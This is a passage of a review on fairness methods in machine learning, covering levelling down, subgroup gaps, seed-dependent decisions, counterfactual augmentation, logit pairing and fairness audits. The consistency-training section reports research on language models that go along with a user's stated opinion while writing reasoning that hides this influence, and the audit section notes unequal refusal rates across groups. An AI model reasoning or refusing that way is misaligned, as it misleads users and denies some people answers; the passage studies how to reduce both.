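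The evidence for another recent remedy is weaker. In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) added a label to each training image recording how it had been altered. On ImageNet, the standard deviation of clean error across classes was 15.7 points with ordinary training, 17.8 with adversarial training and 16.8 with the extra labels, which therefore removed about half of the increase. Accuracy under attack rose from 29.7% to 67.3%, only six points below clean accuracy. The researchers tested only PGD attacks, so the gap may be small because the attacks failed to find the most harmful changes.

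### Levelling down

The range of class accuracies can also shrink because the best classes get worse. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) evaluates its method by this range on five datasets. If the best class falls from 95% to 90% and the worst stays at 60%, the range shrinks by five points although no class has improved.

When this happens with groups of people, it is called levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some groups worse off and none better off. Suppose a hospital can choose between three versions of a screening tool that all have the same false-positive rate.

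| Version | Cases detected, group A | Cases detected, group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Levelled down | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Improved for group B | 90% | 82% | 8 |

A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the second version, although it misses more cases in both groups than the original. The third version helps group B and harms nobody, but has a larger gap.

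In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that existing fairness methods for image classifiers reduced gaps by lowering performance for every group, with the largest losses in the groups that had done best. The face-recognition penalty that left the network almost useless for everyone is an extreme case of this.

Zietlow and colleagues argue that methods designed for simple models are unsuitable for large networks. A penalty can make a simple model, which cannot fit everyone, fit one group better at another's expense. It has little to correct in a large network that can already fit both groups' training examples. In their comparison, only their own method improved performance for the disadvantaged groups. It used augmentation and adapted it to the groups that needed it.

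Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) examine the ethics and law of levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that researchers usually treat fairness as equality between groups without asking whether anyone benefits. They propose minimum performance standards that a model would have to meet for every group. If the hospital required at least 80% detection in each group, it would reject the original and levelled-down versions and accept the one that improved detection in group B.

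A minimum standard leaves some questions of fairness open. Someone has to choose the minimum, and a tool that detected 99% of cases in group A and 81% in group B would also pass. A developer could meet a detection standard by flagging nearly everyone as ill, so the hospital would also need a limit on false positives. It could still compare the gaps between groups in the versions that met both requirements.

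### Sharing a fixed number of places

Equalising is easier to defend when a programme shares out a fixed number of places. Suppose a programme has 500 places for two groups, with 600 people in need in group A and 400 in group B. At first it reaches 330 of the people in need in group A (55%) and 140 in group B (35%), and the other 30 places go to people who are not in need. If the programme equalises these rates at 47% and stays equally accurate, it reaches 282 people in need in group A and 188 in group B, so 48 places move from group A to group B.

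This redistributes places rather than levelling down, because each place taken from one group benefits someone in the other. Whether it is fair depends on the two groups' claims to them. Rodolfa and colleagues' results from public programmes suggest that equal accuracy can be a realistic assumption.

Diagnosis is different because missing a tumour in group A does not help anyone in group B. Lending can resemble either case. A bank with a fixed budget can give a refused applicant's loan to someone else, but a bank that could fund both applicants does not help group B by refusing a reliable borrower in group A. The defence therefore depends on whether the number of places is fixed and whether the programme fills them all.

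### Groups within groups

A model can treat every listed group equally but treat combinations of those groups very differently. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four categories (men in group A, women in group A, men in group B and women in group B) and adds a penalty on differences between groups A and B and between men and women.

| Applicants | Accepted before | Accepted after |
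|---|---|---|
| Group A, men | 60 | 80 |
| Group A, women | 60 | 20 |
| Group B, men | 40 | 20 |
| Group B, women | 40 | 80 |

Before the change, the employer accepted 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Afterwards it accepts 50% of each group, and 50% of both men and women. But the largest difference in acceptance rate between the four combinations of group and sex has grown from 20 to 60 percentage points. Although the penalty was meant to help group B, the acceptance rate for men in that group has halved.

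Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this problem fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They propose checking many subgroups defined by combinations of characteristics. Listing them all quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 full combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people would average fewer than ten people per combination.

Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population to limit the influence of tiny subgroups. In the example, men in group B are a quarter of the applicants, and their acceptance rate is 30 percentage points below the 50% average, so their score is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. A subgroup with 1% of the applicants and no acceptances would score 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. The weighting makes the estimates more reliable, but it permits severe harm to small subgroups.

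Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup can be computationally very hard. In practice, they search for it with an ordinary learning program. Training becomes a game like the one in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, except that one player looks for a subgroup that the model treats unfairly.

This kind of check can only cover characteristics the developer has recorded. The developer also has to include them in the check, because a penalty that improves results for one characteristic can worsen them for another, as happened with age in the chest X-ray study by Cherepanova and colleagues.

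### Decisions that depend on the training run

Even if every subgroup does equally well, a person's result may depend on the random seed. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, measured whether fairness methods increase this dependence. They trained ten models that differed only in their seeds, applied fairness methods to them and compared the results in two ways:

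- Ambiguity is the share of people who receive different decisions from at least two of the models.
- Score variation is the standard deviation of one person's scores across the models. It is zero if every model gives the same score and just over 0.5 if five models give a score of 0 and five a score of 1.

Equal accuracy across groups does not limit ambiguity. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 10% of the people in every group, but no two models are wrong about the same person. Everyone then receives a wrong decision from one model and a correct one from the other nine. Long and colleagues prove that such a set of models can exist for any dataset with enough people in each group, although ordinary training does not necessarily produce one.

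The researchers then used data on 50,000 people who took a Brazilian school-leaving exam. The models predicted whether each person's grade was above the median, and the researchers measured the gap between groups as the average difference in their true-positive and false-positive rates. Fairness methods reduced this gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, including the one from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, scores became more consistent for about half of the people but much less consistent for the other half. In one student-performance task, predictions for 20% of students were comparable to a coin toss.

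A fairness constraint can increase disagreement between models, because ruling out the single best model can leave several others tied for best. In an example by Long and colleagues, a model accepts everyone above a cut-off on a single feature. The most accurate cut-off produces a group gap of 0.15. When the developer limits the gap to 0.10, two other cut-offs tie for the highest accuracy. One model accepts people whose values lie between these two cut-offs, and the other rejects them.

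Score variation can exaggerate the change in actual decisions, because the reductions method gives most people scores close to 0 or 1. Suppose five of ten ordinary models give an applicant a score of 0.48 and the other five give 0.52. The standard deviation is only about 0.02, but the decision already depends on the seed. If a fairness method turned these scores into 0 and 1, the standard deviation would rise above 0.5 without changing any decision. Scores varied about as much under weak fairness constraints as under strong ones, which fits this explanation.

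However, the results on the Adult dataset in *Different Horses for Different Courses* suggest that the decisions themselves can also become less consistent. The effect depends on the method. One method tested by Long and colleagues gives only yes-or-no answers, but its models gave the same answer for 90% of people.

### Averaging models and declining to decide

Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of several fair models. For any one person, the probability that two independent averages of m models differ by at least v is no more than

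4 · exp(−v²m / 2)

With 30 models, the probability of a difference of 0.5 or more is at most 9%. The formula gives no useful limit for a difference of 0.1 unless the developer trains hundreds of models. In the experiments, however, averaging only 30 models on the Brazilian data, or 17 on a dataset of American high-school students, reduced the largest score variations to the level of the original models. The group gap stayed small, although the researchers could not prove that it always would.

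Averaging models can stabilise scores without making decisions more consistent. Suppose half of all possible training runs would give an applicant a score of 1 and accept her, and half would give her a score of 0 and reject her. The average of 30 models would usually fall between 0.4 and 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would still accept or reject her almost at random. The proof that decisions also become consistent assumes that few averaged scores are near the threshold, which is least likely to be true for the people whose decisions were most arbitrary.

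*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) combines averaging with abstention. The developer sets a required level of agreement among the models, and the program makes no prediction for people whose results fall below it. An employer could then review those applications by hand. This avoids presenting an arbitrary prediction as a firm one, but the result depends on how well and consistently the reviewers decide.

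Training enough models can also be too expensive. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, give the example of HireVue, a recruitment company whose models assess written answers and video interviews. They add that averaging several models trained on the same dataset cannot remove the effects of arbitrary choices made when collecting it.

Inconsistent decisions make it harder for job applicants to know which applications are worth the effort. Advice on how to improve may also stop being useful when the employer updates its model. Some demographic groups face more of this inconsistency than others, and Ganesh and colleagues argue that Canadian anti-discrimination law could treat this difference in hiring as discrimination.

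## The same methods in language models

Fairness penalties and data augmentation can both be applied to text. A developer can often change which group a text mentions by replacing a single word. The developer can then add the altered copy to the training data, or penalise the model for treating the two versions differently.

### Swapping identity terms

In counterfactual data augmentation, the developer copies the training texts, swaps gendered or other identity terms in the copies, and trains on both versions. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, define it for a dataset D of texts x with correct answers y. If c is the swap, the new training set is

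D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}

The answer y stays the same because the developer assumes that the swap is irrelevant to the task, as with a mirrored photograph.

One of their tasks was coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. They give this pair of sentences:

- "The doctor ran because he is late."
- "The doctor ran because she is late."

The pronoun refers to the doctor in both versions. A program trained mostly on text about male doctors may connect "doctor" more strongly with "he" than with "she", and training on both versions counteracts this.

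A swap can also make a text false. "Queen Elizabeth reigned for 70 years" would become "King Elizabeth reigned for 70 years", although there was no such king. Lu and colleagues therefore left a gendered word unchanged when it referred to a named person. They also needed grammatical information, because "her" should become "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I saw her car".

They measured bias as the average difference between a program's scores for the "he" and "she" versions across many occupations. They compared swapping with an earlier method that removes the gender component from the word embeddings (lists of numbers) that represent words such as "doctor" inside a program.

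| Method | Bias | Coreference score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 67.2 |
| Altered embeddings | 2.03 | 67.1 |
| Swapped copies | 1.03 | 67.4 |
| Both | 0.51 | 67.1 |

Combining the methods was riskier in a second program, which kept adjusting its embeddings during training. Swapping alone cut the bias from 2.95 to 0.93. When the researchers also altered the embeddings before and after training, the bias reversed, favouring "she" by 2.89. The test gives swapping an advantage, because the researchers produced the test sentences with the same kind of swap they used in training.

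*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used a harder test called WinoBias. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The manager thanked the cleaner because he had tidied the office." The "he" refers to the cleaner, although most cleaners in US labour statistics are women. Zhao and colleagues replaced names with codes before swapping gendered words, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". The table shows a neural network's F1 scores before and after they combined this swapping with altered embeddings.

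| Sentences | Pronoun fits the stereotype: before / after | Pronoun contradicts it: before / after | Gap: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need knowledge of the world | 74.9 / 62.4 | 47.7 / 60.3 | 27.2 / 2.1 |
| Grammar also gives the answer | 88.6 / 78.4 | 77.3 / 78.0 | 11.3 / 0.4 |

On the first type of sentence, the gains and losses cancelled out. On the second type, the gap closed almost entirely because the program did worse on sentences that fit the stereotype, and its average score fell from 82.9 to 78.2. This resembles levelling down. The score on an ordinary coreference benchmark fell by only 0.7 points, so this benchmark would not have revealed the loss.

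Swapping is harder in languages where other words must agree with a person's gender. In Spanish, changing "el médico cansado" ("the tired doctor") to the feminine "la médica cansada" alters all three words. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) describes a rough solution, which is to swap the English sentences and have an existing system translate them. If that system tends to translate "doctor" as masculine even when the sentence contains "her", the new training examples will repeat its bias. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) analyse a related problem in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, showing mathematically that augmentation may fail to make a model ignore a misleading feature if the program that alters the text has to estimate the text's most likely context.

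### A penalty on the difference between versions

Counterfactual logit pairing turns the swap into a penalty. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, developed it for classifiers that detect toxic comments. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. With logit pairing, training minimises

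Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary loss, x′ is a copy of comment x with a different identity term, and λ is the penalty weight. The logit g(x) is the classifier's score before it is converted to a probability. Probabilities of 98% and 2% correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair adds about 7.8λ to the objective.

Garg and colleagues trained their classifiers on Wikipedia comments and tested them on comments from another forum. They compared logit pairing against both augmentation and "blindness", which replaces every identity term on a list with the same marker. The table shows the average difference in predicted toxicity between short non-toxic comments and their swapped copies.

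| Method | 35 terms used in training | Terms not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

With λ = 5, logit pairing removed almost all of the difference for terms used in training but only about a sixth of it for new terms. The smaller improvement may be partly due to chance, because a variant that applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments slightly increased the difference for new terms, to 0.095.

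Augmentation helped less because it rewards the model for answering each version correctly but doesn't directly reward it for giving the versions equal answers. It left the prediction at 82% for the "gay" sentence and 11% for the "straight" one. Logit pairing brought both to 14%, which corrected the first prediction but made the second worse.

Equal predictions are sometimes wrong, because "That's so gay" is often an insult and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric, and expected fewer of them among non-toxic comments. But when they applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, the difference in predictions on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The network had learned to represent the identity terms almost identically, so it treated them alike in toxic comments too.

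This made the classifier miss more toxic comments. Among toxic comments that mentioned an identity, the ordinary classifier caught 83 that the λ = 5 version missed, and the λ = 5 version caught only 20 that the ordinary one missed. An author judged 27 of the 83 to be asymmetric, which leaves two-thirds of the new misses unexplained. The problem did not show up in the overall AUC, which stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

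The effect on equalised odds was also mixed. With λ = 5, the average difference between identity groups in the share of non-toxic comments correctly recognised fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the difference for toxic comments rose from 0.082 to 0.112. A classifier can treat paired sentences alike and still make more uneven errors on real toxic comments.

### Bias that remains after debiasing

Replacing or neutralising gendered words doesn't remove everything associated with gender. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods of debiasing word embeddings. One alters the embeddings after training, as in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, and the other changes the training loss, much as a fairness penalty does. Both define a word's bias as how far it lies along the direction from "she" to "he", and both greatly reduce bias by this measure.

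Gonen and Goldberg found that words with similar stereotypes still clustered together after debiasing. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took 5,000 words with strong original gender associations, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and had it predict the original association of the rest. It was 89% accurate for the first debiasing method and 97% for the second, compared with about 98% before debiasing and 50% for guessing.

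They conclude that the methods mostly hide the bias. Their results show that a hiring program could still learn to prefer words associated with men, but they did not test such a program, and information that can be recovered does not necessarily affect decisions. They also chose strongly gendered words, which made gender easier to predict. Neither method augments the data, so the results do not show how much bias remains after swapping.

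*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) compared counterfactual data augmentation with four other methods on pre-trained language models. Debiasing tended to make the models worse at predicting text. This can make bias scores misleading, because a model that chose words at random would show no preference for stereotypes. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, altering the embeddings of a finished language model cut measured bias by 72% but made the model almost useless, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 83 to 1,128. Counterfactual data augmentation reduced bias by 46% or 85%, depending on the version, and raised perplexity by less than one point.

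### Edits that reverse the answer

Identity swaps change a detail that should not matter and keep the answer. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) did the opposite by paying people to reverse the verdict of film reviews with as few changes as possible. One editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes", and three stars to eight.

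The edits weaken shortcuts without anyone having to identify them first. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. Editors reversed the verdict without changing the genre, so each genre word appeared with both verdicts. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, after training on 3,400 reviews.

| Test data | Original reviews only | Half original, half edited |
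|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Training on edited reviews lowered performance by 1.7 percentage points on the original type of review but raised it by about four to five points on new sources. It helped in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of model and three new sources.

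The benefit did not extend to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared training a similar model on 8,300 original and edited examples with training it on 8,300 ordinary ones. The edited examples gave no advantage on text from new sources. Adding them did improve on training with the 1,700 original examples alone, but a similar amount of any new data would have done the same. The edited examples were also less varied, with about 30% fewer distinct four-word phrases.

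On one test, models trained with edited examples did worse than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test added "and false is not true" to sentences, which introduces a negation without changing their meaning. Huang and colleagues suspect that the editors had often used negation to create contradictions, and that this strengthened an existing shortcut.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how an edit can teach a model to ignore useful evidence. Suppose a text says two children are eating. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors only change the verb, the number stays the same when the answer changes, so the model learns to ignore the number.

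In a small linear example of the effect, the answer is 1 or −1, and three features (the verb, the number and a shortcut) each equal the answer plus an independent error of variance 1. In new data, the shortcut contains only its error. Each edit moves the chosen features to the values typical of the opposite answer.

| Training data | Weight on verb | Weight on number | Weight on shortcut | Squared error on new data |
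|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| With edits to the verb | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| With edits to verb and number | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

Editing only the verb removes the shortcut, but the model also loses the number and performs worse than it does with no edits. Editing both reliable features gives the best result.

Joshi and He found the same pattern in real data. Models trained on edits that inserted words reached 79% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 75% for models trained on ordinary examples. But on edits that added or removed a negation, they reached only 55%, compared with 69% for the models trained on ordinary examples. Training on more types of edit improved accuracy on data from new sources. Broader edits also transferred better. On a question-answering dataset, training on edits that replaced individual words improved accuracy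 on several other types of edit.

These findings are compatible with the gains in sentiment analysis. Reviewers express an opinion in many places, so an editor who reverses a review usually has to change several kinds of evidence. In language inference, changing one word is often enough to change the label.

### Training for consistent answers

Current language models write answers, often with their reasoning, so a developer can't simply compare two scores. Consistency training applies the idea of logit pairing to written responses. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used it to reduce the influence of irrelevant cues in a prompt. "Bias" here means any systematic influence of such a cue, not necessarily unfairness to a group. For example, a model may agree with an opinion the user stated and write supporting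 reasoning that doesn't mention the user's opinion.

Suppose the prompt x asks whether 91 is a prime number, and the model replies that it isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91. Call this response r. The developer then creates a second prompt x′ by adding "I think the answer is yes", and trains the model to give the original response to the new prompt. Training minimises

−log p(r | x′)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the response. If this probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the loss falls from about 1.6 to 0.1.

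Logit pairing can reduce its penalty by changing the prediction for either version of a sentence, as when the classifier's toxicity score for "Some people are straight" rose. Consistency training uses the model's own response to the prompt without the cue as a fixed target, so the developer doesn't need to know the correct answer.

Chua and colleagues tested nine forms of biased reasoning on seven question-answering tasks. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, against one form reduced that form by 86% on tasks not used in training. It reduced the other forms by 37% on average. If a cue had biased 30 of 100 answers, these reductions would leave about 4 and 19 biased answers. The 37% reduction is evidence that the model learned something more general than ignoring one phrase, but the average could include some cues with little or no improvement. Newer models may respond differently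 to both the cues and the training.

The objective creates two risks. If the model wrongly says that 91 is prime without the cue, consistency training teaches it to repeat the mistake when the user correctly disagrees. Training can also teach the model to ignore relevant information in a user's opinion. Someone who writes "I think this drug is unsafe for me because I'm allergic to penicillin" has given a reason that should change the answer. A developer therefore has to separate irrelevant opinions from relevant facts, just as Garg and colleagues had to separate symmetric pairs from asymmetric ones.

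For hiring, a developer could use the applicant's name as the cue and train the model to write the same assessment whichever name appears. This kind of training has worked on question-answering tasks, but it may not work on long applications, where hobbies, schools and past employers may also reveal a person's group.

### Whether the tests can detect an improvement

In *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue that fairness problems persist mainly because researchers can't reliably tell which remedies work. Results depend on prompt wording, randomness in the responses, the scoring method and the treatment of refusals, so two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

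To illustrate this, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted texts containing words associated with stereotypes. The table gives the highest rate among the four groups.

| Type of text | Highest rate in any group |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |
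| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Human-resources memo | 4% |

An auditor with a 5% limit would approve the model if they tested it on memos (4%) and reject it if they tested it on stories (23%). Applicant descriptions (6.5%) would also exceed the limit, but each rate comes from about 200 texts, so the 4% and 6.5% rates have standard errors of at least 1.4 and 1.7 points, and neither differs reliably from 5%. The 23% rate is far too high to be due to chance.

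These rates measure how much the model stereotypes, not how differently it treats the groups. The four groups differed by no more than six percentage points on any measure, averaged over all types of text. The variation between types of text may also be a real difference in the model's behaviour, since a story gives more room for stereotyped descriptions than a memo. If so, tests with memos are reasonable evidence for an employer who uses the model to write memos, but not for a publisher who uses it to write stories.

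An audit that ignores refusals can miss another form of unequal treatment. Suppose a model answers all 100 requests about group A and 70 of 100 about group B, and 10% of its answers about each group contain a stereotype. The audit would show the same stereotype rate for both groups, although users asking about group B received 30 fewer answers. Vladimirova and colleagues cite evidence that refusal rates differ by gender, religion, nationality and sexual orientation, but they found almost no refusals in their own audit.

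Vladimirova and colleagues propose that anyone who claims to have improved a model's fairness should publish a "Fairness Card". It would list the prompts, groups, sampling settings, scoring method and treatment of refusals, and state whether the tests covered the model alone or the whole product. A developer could still choose prompts that make the model look fair, as they acknowledge, but others could see those prompts and repeat the test with different ones.

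One objection is that unfairness starts with the training data and developers' decisions, so these need attention first. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that without comparable tests, nobody can tell whether better data reduced the harm or only moved it, such as from stereotyped answers to refusals. This is a good argument for better evaluation, but it doesn't show that poor evaluation is the main cause of unfairness. Even if a complete Fairness Card for the Qwen model reported the 23% rate in stories, the developer would still need an effective way to lower it.
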